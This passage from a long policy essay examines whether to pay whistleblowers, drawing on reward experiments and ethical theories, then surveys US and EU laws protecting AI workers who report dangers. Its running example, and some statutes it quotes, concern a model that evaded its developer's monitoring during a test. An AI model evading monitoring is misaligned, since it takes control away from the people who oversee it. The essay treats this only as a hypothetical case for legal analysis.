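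Managers may also value silence. In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier (2023) ran a game in which a manager could steal from a third party and then choose whether to entrust money to the employee who had seen the theft. Managers were more willing to entrust money to an employee who had kept quiet. When employees had both anonymity and a guaranteed income, theft nearly disappeared, but managers became less willing to entrust money to them because they had lost silence as a sign of loyalty. An employee who reports may therefore lose a manager's trust, which a single payment does not restore.

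### When a reward reduced reporting

The clearest case of a reward backfiring comes from a real workplace. *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* (Fiorin, 2021) describes a phone survey, run with the Afghan Ministry of Education, that asked 2,040 employees at 151 schools which of their colleagues had been absent. Unannounced visits a few months earlier had found about 18 per cent of staff absent.

Fiorin offered randomly chosen employees money for each absent colleague they named. He also told some employees that the ministry might see their answers, and gave examples of the penalties absentees could face. He promised the others that the ministry would not see their answers. The table shows the percentage who reported an absence from the previous week.

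| Could the colleague face punishment? | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 15 | 10 |
| No | 6 | 12 |

Without rewards, employees reported more when their answers could have consequences, so many evidently wanted to reduce absence. Payment reduced reporting when reports could harm colleagues. The same sum increased reporting when they could not, so it can't have been too small to motivate people. Fear of reprisals doesn't explain the drop either, since paid and unpaid employees thought reporting equally risky.

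Interviews a few months later pointed to a moral objection. About 42 per cent of employees thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69 per cent thought paid reporting was. The reward reduced reporting only in schools where most of the staff objected to it. It did not make the reports less accurate.

### Why the results conflict

Wallmeier contrasts Fiorin's result with the laboratory experiments, in which rewards raised reporting. The results probably differ partly because of whom the reports would harm. The Afghan employees would have been taking money to harm a particular colleague, often in a small, close community. The laboratory "manager" was a stranger in a role that lasted about an hour. In most American reward programmes the penalty falls on a company, which makes the reward feel less like payment for betraying a friend. But in a small AI team, reporting a missing test result may endanger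 the job of the one person who wrote the safety report. Beri and Baker also note that the AI industry is fairly close-knit, which could make reporting more socially damaging.

Approval from colleagues seems to matter at least as much as approval from the public. A reward may do little to weaken safety researchers' motives if most of those at a company regard it as fair replacement for a lost salary, but even a large reward could discourage the people with the best information if they regard it as a bribe. Nobody appears to have tested which view is more common among AI workers.

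The size of the payment is a less reliable guide. Small rewards look riskiest in theory, because they could weaken the moral motive without making up for what whistleblowers lose by reporting, yet 50 cents was enough to increase reporting in Schmolke and Utikal's game. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan which suggests that rewards fail to motivate people when they are too small and can reduce reporting when they are too large. However, qui tam suits became more common when American courts increased awards that were already large, so the increase did not deter most potential whistleblowers there.

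The seriousness of the harm also affects how much a reward can add. Feldman and Lobel's participants were more willing to report conduct they considered severe. One of the drug-company whistleblowers doubted that a cream for nappy rash would have inspired the same courage, explaining, "I didn't want to be responsible for somebody dying." People convinced that lives are at stake may need little financial encouragement, though they may still need an income. A reward probably makes more difference to people who are only partly convinced.

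### What a laboratory cannot reproduce about losing a career

Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, review methods ranging from imagined scenarios to economic games, and call designing a valid study of whistleblowing important but challenging. Losing a career is the hardest part to imitate. Participants earned about €9 on average in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment and $29 in Butler and colleagues'. They risked only small sums, remained anonymous and didn't have to work with the other participants afterward.

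The rewards in both experiments were also unrealistic, because they were certain, arrived the same day and exceeded the cost of reporting. For the drug-company whistleblowers, the losses came first and the cases took an average of 4.9 years. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry afterwards. Thirteen of the 26 whistleblowers had stress-related health problems, and one described losing two houses, several cars and a retirement fund. Most thought the money was small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers, although 22 still believed what they had done was important.

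The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether payment weakens a moral motive than about whether it can persuade someone to give up a profession. A reward that doubles reporting when reporting costs 30 cents might have no effect on someone with a mortgage and a visa that depends on her employer.

Laboratory participants also knew what the wrongdoer had done. The engineer who notices a missing test result does not know whether she has found a cover-up or a corrected mistake. If she thinks reporting is equally likely to be right or wrong, *p* is one half and the moral term in Butler and colleagues' model is zero, however much she cares. A reward then has little moral motive to crowd out, and even a modest payment could persuade her to report. Her report would be valuable if her suspicion were correct, but payments could also bring in many reports from people who are no surer than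 she is.

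## Is it right to reward someone for a warning?

Rewarding whistleblowers could be wrong even if it brings in more warnings. *Whistle-Blowing for Profit* (Carson, Verdu and Wokutch, 2008) reports that the US Justice Department under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush opposed paying whistleblowers because it thought they should come forward on principle. That objection treats reporting as a duty, so the ethics of rewards depends partly on when people have that duty.

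### When must an insider speak?

The business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer. One of his main examples was the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee *may* take a concern to the public under three conditions:

- The company's product or policy will do serious harm to its workers or the public.
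- She has told her immediate superior about the threat.
- Her superior did nothing effective, and she has tried the other internal channels, up to the board if necessary.

She *must* go public if two further conditions hold:

- She has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right.
- She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to her.

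The AI engineer who notices that a worrying test result is missing from her company's safety report might ask about it inside the company and get no answer. De George might then permit her to go public, provided that "will do serious harm" can mean "may well do serious harm". He would not require her to, because a gap in a report is not convincing evidence of danger. His conditions will seldom oblige anyone to warn of a danger that is still uncertain.

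The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), argues that too many whistleblowers are exceptions to this standard theory for it to hold as a rule. The theory relies on a duty to prevent serious harm when one can do so without much sacrifice, but whistleblowers usually sacrifice a lot. Many reveal wrongs that cause no obvious harm, or harm that is already over, and few prevent any harm. Davis discusses Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had opposed launching *Challenger* in cold weather, and after it broke apart in 1986, he gave the official inquiry evidence that embarrassed his employer, when it was too late to save the seven astronauts.

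Davis proposes that the duty comes from complicity. An insider must disclose what she has learned through her work if she belongs voluntarily to a legitimate organisation that is committing a serious moral wrong, and her work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. The duty holds only if these things are true and she is justified in believing them. On this account, Boisjoly had to testify because silence would have made him part of his company's wrongdoing, whether or not his testimony saved anyone.

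This explains why an engineer who signed off a dangerous part has a stronger duty to report it than a passer-by. It explains less well why a cleaner who finds the hidden test results on a desk should report them. Her work contributes almost nothing to the danger, yet it would be strange if she were free to ignore a threat to thousands of people. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* defends a wider idea of complicity, in which someone who knows that a colleague is harassing his students becomes complicit by failing to report it. It seems simpler to accept that people can have a duty to report either because they are contributing to a wrong or because they can prevent a serious harm.

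Davis's account also requires actual wrongdoing. If a company lawfully takes a risk that some experts consider reasonable, its engineers may not be complicit in any wrongdoing.

### Whose duty is it?

Ceva and Bocchiola (2018), in *Is whistleblowing a duty?*, argue that reporting as an individual act of dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty. They think the duty to report should be part of an organisation's ordinary accountability practices, so that raising a concern becomes part of the job. In their later survey, *Theories of whistleblowing* (2019), they recommend using this view alongside one that treats whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience. Santoro (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Complicity in Normative Theorizing on Political Corruption*, argues that disclosures should remain a last resort.

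In *Obligatory whistleblowing* (2019), Eric Boot uses the idea of complicity to argue that civil servants are obliged to disclose government wrongdoing. In *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (2022), he raises the difficulty that whistleblowers may face dismissal or even prison, which makes their acts look supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty demands.

Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, counts reporting among a citizen's duties, like jury service. The duty to tell the authorities arises only if the conduct is genuinely wrong and the authorities have the will and the power to act. The prospect of serious personal harm can override it, and she thinks ordinary citizens have no obligation to risk their lives to report a crime. For a new technology, the condition about the authorities may be the harder one to meet, because an engineer has little duty to take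 her evidence to an agency if nobody there can understand it.

Delmas (2015) comes closest to covering lawful dangers. In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, she argues that leaking state secrets can be justified even if the secret programme is legal, because the public ought to know about some policies and debate them. She adds that the whistleblower should generally try lawful routes first, unless they would be useless, and take care to limit the harm. Her argument depends on what democratic governments owe their citizens, so it would apply to a private company only if the company's choices affected the public in a similar way, as a decision to release a very dangerous AI model might.

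Under most of these accounts, the engineer may report but is not obliged to. A reward would therefore often pay her for something optional, which makes the reward easier to defend.

### Fairness

The argument from fairness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning that averts a danger benefits the whole public.
2. Giving the warning often costs the whistleblower her job, her career or her health.
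3. When many people share a benefit, it is unfair to leave one of them with the cost if the others can easily help to bear it.
4. The public should therefore cover the whistleblower's losses.

This argument supports compensating a whistleblower for her losses, but not paying her more than that. Once the public has made up those losses as far as money can, including stress and the loss of her profession, she no longer bears an unfair share of the burden.

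The amount of compensation this would involve is unclear, because estimates of how often whistleblowers suffer vary widely. Carson and colleagues cite one survey in which more than 60 per cent said they had lost their jobs, and others in which between 6 and 38 per cent had suffered retaliation. A flat payment to every whistleblower would give money to many who had lost nothing, so to be fair, the payment should depend on each person's losses.

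It is fairer to cover every whistleblower's losses than to spend the same money on a large award for one of them. Suppose that reporting costs each of five whistleblowers $200,000, and that a reward programme will pay $1 million to only one of them. On average, each gets back exactly what she loses, so someone might defend the award as fair compensation for a gamble, even if it looks like a windfall afterwards. But four of the five still end up $200,000 poorer, and the public could have paid all five in full with the same $1 million.

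Critics also object that nobody should be paid for doing their duty. Yet governments pay jurors and soldiers, and few people think this corrupts jury service. Having a duty to serve doesn't mean having to do so at one's own expense. The objection is stronger against rewards that leave the whistleblower with a profit, since jurors don't receive a share of the fine.

Payment can even help create a duty to report. De George and Delmas both accept that serious personal harm can release someone from that duty. If a fund reliably replaced the engineer's salary and paid her lawyer, she would have less excuse for staying silent.

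Fairness is more complicated for a whistleblower whose own work contributed to the wrong. On Davis's account, such a whistleblower reports to avoid taking part in it, and the public doesn't normally pay people to stop doing wrong. But if her employer dismisses her for reporting, she has still suffered an injustice. The employer should compensate her first, and the public should help only if the employer can't or won't.

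### Prevention

Someone who cares mainly about averting harm can argue for rewards in this way:

1. The public has a strong reason to avert serious harm if it can do so at a reasonable cost.
2. Some insiders who would otherwise stay silent will report in time if the public offers them enough money.
3. The offer won't cause comparable harm elsewhere or violate anyone's rights.
4. The public should therefore offer enough to bring those insiders forward.

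The prevention argument can justify paying whistleblowers more than they lose by reporting. If an engineer would lose $500,000 by reporting but would speak only for $800,000, it supports paying the extra $300,000, provided that the expected harm is large enough. The only reason it gives for paying people who would have reported anyway is that a programme can't identify them and must keep its promises to be believed. It also favours announcing rewards in advance, because an unexpected payment afterwards can influence only future whistleblowers.

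The second premise is an empirical claim. Carson and colleagues estimate that the False Claims Act produced benefits of $26.8 billion to $97.7 billion between 1997 and 2001, against costs of $1.88 billion. But $22.4 billion of even their lowest benefit estimate comes from an assumption that the Act reduced fraud against the government by 5 per cent. They also seem to count the expense of bringing cases twice, and correcting this would reduce the costs to about $1.3 billion. Without any deterrence, the listed benefits would still be about three times the corrected costs, which is a more modest but more believable case for the Act. Nobody could yet make the same calculation for an AI catastrophe.

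A person who has a duty to report and waits for money can look like someone demanding a ransom. Delmas cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who regarded taking money to conceal a crime from the police as blackmail. The engineer would commit a similar wrong if she told the government that she knew of a serious danger and would reveal it for $5 million. A reward offered in advance is different because the public sets the terms, and nobody has to threaten silence to receive it. The insider may still be acting badly if she would have let people die without the reward, but the public isn't wrong to guard against that by offering one.

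A more serious problem is that insiders might delay reporting, because a False Claims Act award grows with the damage. Carson and colleagues agree that waiting for a larger award is wrong. They reply that people greedy enough to wait would probably never have reported without a reward, and that a late report of fraud is better than none because the fraudster can repay the money. They admit that it would be "a different matter altogether" if people died while somebody delayed reporting a safety hazard. The prevention argument therefore counts against any reward for safety warnings that increases with the danger.

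### Loyalty and informers

The prevention argument also assumes that rewards do little harm elsewhere. But according to Carson and colleagues, some critics of the False Claims Act feared that it would create a nation of snitches.

Some governments have encouraged people to inform, with terrible results. Delmas describes how the Soviet Union set quotas for denunciations, and how people in Nazi Germany reported neighbours for listening to foreign radio, often to settle petty grudges. Much of what they reported was harmless, and she concludes that nobody can have a duty to report harmless conduct, even if it is illegal. A programme limited to serious dangers would avoid the worst of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), private suits for a share of a penalty were once common in America, but in federal law they survive only in the False Claims Act and in laws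 protecting American Indians. Paying for one kind of report evidently need not lead to paying for every kind.

Loyalty to colleagues is a harder matter. Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, accept that employees owe loyalty to one another as well as to the organisation. This gives the engineer a reason to raise her concern internally first if anyone is likely to listen, but it does not require her to help hide a danger to outsiders. Delmas points out that how strongly a promise binds depends partly on its content, and that a gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder has no duty to do so.

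But rewards could damage trust even if every report concerned a real danger. Carson and colleagues consider this harm insignificant in most cases, arguing that people who don't commit or condone fraud have little to fear. Honest safety engineers have more to fear than honest accountants, because their work includes recording doubts and admitting mistakes. If a colleague might earn millions by reporting such a note, engineers may write fewer of them, and the organisation would lose the warnings it most needs. The Afghan school employees in Fiorin's study reported less when he paid them to name absent colleagues, so the discomfort about informing is real. It would help to reward reports that managers concealed a danger, and to leave honest errors to ordinary safety reporting.

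### Desert

To deserve something is to merit it because of what one has done. The argument from desert also has three premises:

1. An insider who knowingly takes a serious personal risk to protect other people does something admirable.
2. The people she protects owe her gratitude, and they owe more of it if she took a greater risk.
3. Money is a fitting way for the public to express that gratitude.
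4. The public should therefore pay her something even if she ends up losing nothing.

This supports giving whistleblowers more than compensation, since thanking someone is different from repaying her expenses. A whistleblower can still deserve credit if she had a duty to report. A lifeguard who swims into dangerous water is doing her job, but the swimmer she goes in to save still has reason to thank her.

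It is doubtful that the reward has to be money. The public could express its gratitude with a medal or an apology from the employer, and some whistleblowers might prefer that. The argument also doesn't settle how much to pay. If people owe more to someone who took a greater risk, that justifies paying one whistleblower more than another, but it can't show whether the right sum is $20,000 or $20 million.

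The argument that whistleblowers deserve a reward is also the one most open to the objection that money taints the motive. An insider who reports mainly to get rich hardly merits gratitude. Some philosophers go further and hold that a report is justified only if the motive is good. Kumar and Santoro, who write about leaks of government secrets, suggest a milder test, which a disclosure passes if the whistleblower expects to suffer more harm than she gains. They allow for mixed and even blameworthy motives, and they don't think the test is enough by itself.

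The test gives odd results when applied to a reward programme. Suppose the engineer has a 60 per cent chance of losing $500,000, which is an expected loss of $300,000. She also has a 10 per cent chance of an award. If the award is $2 million, her expected gain is $200,000, which is less than her expected loss, so she passes. If the government raises the award to $5 million, her expected gain is $500,000 and she fails. The danger and the evidence are the same in both cases, so the larger award can't have made her report wrong.

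Carson and colleagues make the point with a different example. An employee reports his company's illegal and life-threatening conduct out of malice, and his report saves many lives. Reporting was right even though he was not admirable. They add that even if rewards lead some people to report for bad reasons, the rewards also help others who want to do right but are terrified of losing their livelihoods. A person who expects a payment may exaggerate, so financial motives are still a reason to check a report carefully.

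Rewards might also make people greedier. Carson and colleagues doubt it, because virtues and vices develop through repeated practice and few people will ever report more than one such case. They draw an analogy to a conscript who deserts at the first danger, where the army revealed his cowardice rather than causing it. Their argument is convincing about individual character, but rewards could still change what coworkers assume about anyone who reports, and the experiments on that question conflict.

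### Are very large awards arbitrary?

By the end of fiscal 2003, the average whistleblower award under the False Claims Act was about $1.65 million in cases that recovered money. Some were far larger. Carson and colleagues mention Chester Walsh, who received more than $13 million for exposing defence fraud at General Electric. A percentage-based award depends on how much money the government recovers, which has little to do with how much courage the report took. Two engineers might take the same risk to report equally dangerous defects, yet one might receive a hundred times as much because her employer was larger.

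Giving a few whistleblowers enormous awards and others nothing might be justified as prevention, because the publicity may persuade workers elsewhere to report, but it can't be justified by fairness or desert. People accept large differences in luck when they play a lottery, and nobody has to take part in a reward programme. But the money in a $50 million award could have supported whistleblowers who received nothing, so defenders of such an award need evidence that it leads to reports that an award a few million dollars smaller would not.

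Carson and colleagues propose capping the reward at $1 million to $1.5 million if the government joins a False Claims Act suit, and $1.5 million to $2 million if it doesn't, rising with inflation. A judge or jury could exceed the cap for someone who had suffered exceptional harm. The cap would remove most of the arbitrariness and much of the temptation to wait. But a senior engineer at a company whose shares have made its staff rich could lose more than that by reporting, so the reward might be too small.

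### Three hard cases

The three arguments often lead to the same conclusion about a brave, honest and innocent whistleblower, but their conclusions differ more for other people. The table shows what payment each argument would support.

| Whistleblower | Fairness | Prevention | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the wrongdoing | Losses caused by reporting, but not by punishment | A reward, unless she started it | Little |
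| Was sincere but wrong | Her losses | Probably her losses | As much as if she had been right |
| Wanted only money but prevented a disaster | Her losses | The full reward | Little or nothing |

Some whistleblowers took part in the wrongdoing they report. Bradley Birkenfeld, for example, helped rich Americans hide money in a Swiss bank, then told the US authorities how the bank did it. He went to prison for his part in the scheme and later received a $104 million award. Under the False Claims Act he would have received nothing, because that law excludes anyone convicted of a crime for their role in the fraud.

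It is hard to see how Birkenfeld deserved such a sum, and taxpayers did not have to compensate him for his time in prison. But people inside a scheme often have the best evidence, and if they can't benefit from reporting it, the other participants can rely on their silence. The law should at least refuse to pay the person who planned the wrong, or someone could create a danger in order to report it. For lesser participants, a reduced award seems better than a ban. *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) suggests a similar gradation for people who leak state secrets. A leaker whose disclosure did not serve the public interest would have no defence, while one who served it but failed to try other routes first, or to limit the harm, would probably receive a lighter sentence.

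A ban on rewarding participants would be especially damaging in a new industry if it covered everyone who had worked on the dangerous product. The engineer may have helped build the model whose test result disappeared, but that work was lawful, and it is the reason she can recognise the danger. She would be a participant in the wrongdoing only if she had helped hide the result.

Now suppose that the engineer raises the missing result with her managers without success, then reports it to a regulator. The regulator finds that the test was faulty and the company was right to drop it, but her employer has meanwhile pushed her out. Existing reward programmes would pay her nothing, although her decision was as brave and sensible as it would have been if the danger had been real. Kumar and Santoro require whistleblowers to believe what they disclose and to have adequate evidence for it, and she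 can meet that standard without being right. The public benefits from having people who will speak up before they are certain, even though some of their warnings will be wrong.

In fairness, she therefore has a strong claim to compensation for her losses. Covering them is also fairly safe, because someone who only gets back what she lost has little to gain by inventing a danger. Paying her more than she lost would be riskier, and unfair to the colleagues she wrongly suspected. Carson and colleagues report that a defence lawyer quoted in the 1980s put the cost of answering even a groundless False Claims Act suit at up to $400,000.

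They also propose financial help before a case ends, if a judge finds the whistleblower's charges credible. The employer might have to keep paying her wages, or she might borrow cheaply from money that the government recovered in earlier cases. A grant would suit her better than a loan, because she would have to repay the loan when the case finished, and if she turned out to be wrong she would be left without a job and in debt.

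Suppose an engineer who cares nothing for the public reports a reactor fault solely to collect an advertised reward of $3 million, and inspectors shut the reactor down a day before it would have failed. The state should pay him in full, because he met the terms of its offer and breaking the promise would discourage other engineers from reporting faults. No one has to admire him, and the state could reasonably pay him without honouring him. If he had known of the fault for six months and waited for the reward to rise, he would have risked other people's lives for money, and the terms of the offer should let the state refuse him some or all of the reward.

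## Which laws cover people who report dangers from AI?

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. An engineer's protection when she reports a danger depends mostly on the law of the state where she works, and often on whether her employer has broken a rule. Since August 2026, the European Union has protected workers who report breaches of the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence.

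The table compares the laws that could help the engineer in the earlier example, whose company's safety report left out a test in which its new model evaded monitoring. The last row is a bill that has not become law.

| Law | What she may report | Who has protection | To whom | Main remedies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Breach of any law or regulation | Employees | Government agencies, managers | Job, lost pay, a civil penalty | None |
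| California SB 53 | Danger from a catastrophic risk, breach of SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the gravest risks | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court order, legal fees | None |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Breach of any law, specific danger to public health or safety | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Public bodies, supervisors | Job, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages | None |
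| EU whistleblower directive | Breach of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Set by each country | None |
| US securities law | Deception of investors, breach of securities rules | Staff of listed companies and their contractors, employees who tip off the SEC | Managers, federal authorities, Congress | Job, lost pay (doubled in some cases) | 10–30% of sanctions over $1 million |
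| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Security lapse, breach of federal law, badly handled danger | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Job, double lost pay, legal costs | None |

### California's two laws

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for workers at frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in California. The section covers employees in every industry who report a breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency or inside the company. It applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company can't defeat a safety researcher's claim by arguing that she was only doing her work.

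Section 1102.5 does not protect workers who report a danger that breaks no rule. As LawAI points out, if a company released a model that its own tests had shown to be extremely helpful for making biological weapons, a worker who warned the government would be protected only if the release broke some rule.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects workers who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken SB 53, or that the employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a "catastrophic risk".

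That term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of a few listed ways, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. LawAI objected to an earlier draft because it would not have covered a model that gave terrorists excellent guidance on conventional explosives, and the final law has the same weakness.

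The draft that LawAI analysed would have protected employees and contractors. The final version protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over it. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

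SB 53 probably protects the colleague who ran the missing test but, oddly, may not protect the engineer who noticed the omission if her job is to train models.

Section 1102.5 may still help her. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and forbids materially misleading statements about such risks. If she reasonably believes that leaving out the test broke those rules, she is reporting a breach of state law, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is. Her position is weaker if the test had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53's duties on companies probably help most AI workers more than its whistleblower clause does, because they make hiding some dangers a breach that any employee can report.

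SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. The state's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the whistleblower clause does not list that office among the recipients of protected reports. A safety researcher who told the office about a danger that broke no law might therefore not be protected from retaliation.

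### New York

New York's general whistleblower law would suit the engineer better. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers any practice that a worker reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require that a rule was broken. Like section 1102.5, it applies even if raising concerns is part of her job.

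A whistleblower must usually make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to an authority. She can skip this if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably fears that a supervisor would destroy evidence.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that most states protect only reports of illegal conduct and describes New York as the exception. Illinois is another exception. Its law protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public, according to LawAI.

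In September 2026, New York's attorney general appealed to AI workers to come forward. The appeal didn't change the statute, but it may encourage people who doubt that anyone would act on their report. It will help engineers in California less, because they probably can't gain the protection of New York's employment law just by sending a report there.

### Europe

The European AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, opened a confidential online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. On 2 August 2026, the whistleblower directive began to protect workers who report breaches of the AI Act. Before then, it protected them only if their reports also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

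The directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority, so a worker who uses the AI Office's channel can qualify for protection. She would still bring any retaliation claim under her own country's law, and remedies differ between countries.

Like section 1102.5, the directive covers only reports of rule breaches. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those to public health, safety and security, so ignoring a grave danger may itself be a breach. The engineer could argue that a model able to evade its monitoring poses such a risk and that her company failed to deal with it.

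An engineer in California could send the AI Office the same evidence, because the Act covers models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based. But European law might not protect her job.

### When securities law helps

Securities law mainly protects investors, so it helps an AI worker who reports a danger only if the company has also misled investors about that danger or broken a disclosure rule. If the company told investors that its model had passed every monitoring test, the missing result would make that statement false, and the engineer would have good reason to report it. Her case would be weaker if the company had never mentioned monitoring, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that a central rule against securities fraud covers false statements and half-truths but not silence alone. The result must also be important to a reasonable investor.

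Some of this law applies to privately held companies. They too can deceive investors, so their workers can send tips to the SEC and qualify for rewards. An employee who has reported to the SEC can also claim double back pay if her employer retaliates. An SEC rule forbids companies to impede anyone from contacting the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, note that the rule applies even if the agreement did not stop anyone from reporting.

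When a company lists its shares, its workers also gain the protection of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Workers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gained it in November 2026. The main benefit is that the act protects internal reports, so an engineer who asks a manager about a suspected deception is protected without first going to the SEC. A listed company must also publish regular accounts of its business and main risks, which gives insiders more official statements to compare with what they know.

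In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. This might cover outside safety testers, although some test models under unpaid partnerships and so might not count as working for a contractor.

If a publicly listed company describes a danger honestly to its investors, securities law would offer an engineer who reports that danger neither protection nor a reward.

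### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in 2025, would fill much of the gap left by the states. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, not only frontier developers. They could report:

- An "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. Nobody needs to have stolen anything yet.
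- A breach of any federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI.
- A failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The clause about danger is the most important because it would give nationwide protection to some warnings about lawful conduct. Federal civil servants already have protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers, so courts have interpreted those words. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a police chief had spoken to a newspaper about a shortage of officers. A federal appeals court considered how likely, imminent and serious the potential harm was. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions would not qualify.

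The engineer has a reasonable case under this legal test because she can name the model, the test and the release date, and any harm could follow within months. She would have more trouble establishing that harm is likely, because one result doesn't show how often the model would evade monitoring in ordinary use. A colleague who fears that some future model will escape human control in ten years would find it much harder to qualify, even if the outcome would be terrible.

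Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately, and that an employer could cite even a cosmetic response as a defence. They overstate the first problem, because the bill requires only that the whistleblower reasonably believe the conduct qualifies. But the phrase has no settled meaning in federal whistleblower law, and the engineer can't know whether her company reran the test until somebody investigates. Deleting the phrase would make the bill clearer without protecting people who report vague fears, since the danger would still have to be substantial and specific.

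Under the bill, workers could report to the attorney general, any regulator or law-enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The bill would not protect reports to journalists or outside safety organisations.

If her employer retaliated, the engineer would complain to the Labor Department under the same procedure and burden of proof as an aviation worker. If the department took longer than 180 days, she could take her case to federal court and have a jury hear it. If she won, she would get her job back with her seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

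The bill allows up to six years for a court case in some circumstances, but the engineer would have to complain to the department before suing, and the aviation procedure allows only 90 days for that. Congress could prevent a dispute by writing a longer deadline for the first complaint into the bill.

No contract could waive these rights. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to defeat a worker's claim, or force her into private arbitration first. The ban on forced arbitration would also help other workers, because a lawsuit leaves a public record they can learn from.

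The bill offers no reward for information, only doubled back pay for workers whose employers have punished them.

### Where the federal proposals stand

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. According to MeriTalk, the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate remained stalled on its own. The Senate would still have to adopt the amendment, and both chambers would have to keep it in the final text.

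A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would give workers less protection because it would not cover reports of dangers that break no law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on it in June. According to the U.S. House's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal AI law, with remedies much like those in Grassley's bill.

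For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. General laws would survive, so workers could still rely on section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York. But courts might decide that the override includes SB 53's whistleblower clause. Californian safety staff would then lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers that break no law, and the draft contains no equivalent.

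In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no protection against retaliation, although Obernolte had also backed the House version of Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel at the Commerce Department through which any member of the public could report a critical safety incident. Officials would have to review reports from frontier developers but could choose whether to review those from the public.

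The engineer might not be able to use this channel. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is an incident if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The result of the missing test would therefore not count if the company had built the test to see whether the model would evade monitoring.

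Another part of the bill could help her more. It would require developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and forbid them from knowingly giving a false impression of them. Violations could bring penalties of up to $1 million a day. An employee in California who reported a violation could rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports about violations of federal as well as state law. An employee in a state with a weaker law might have no protection for the same report.

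The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Who would still be unprotected

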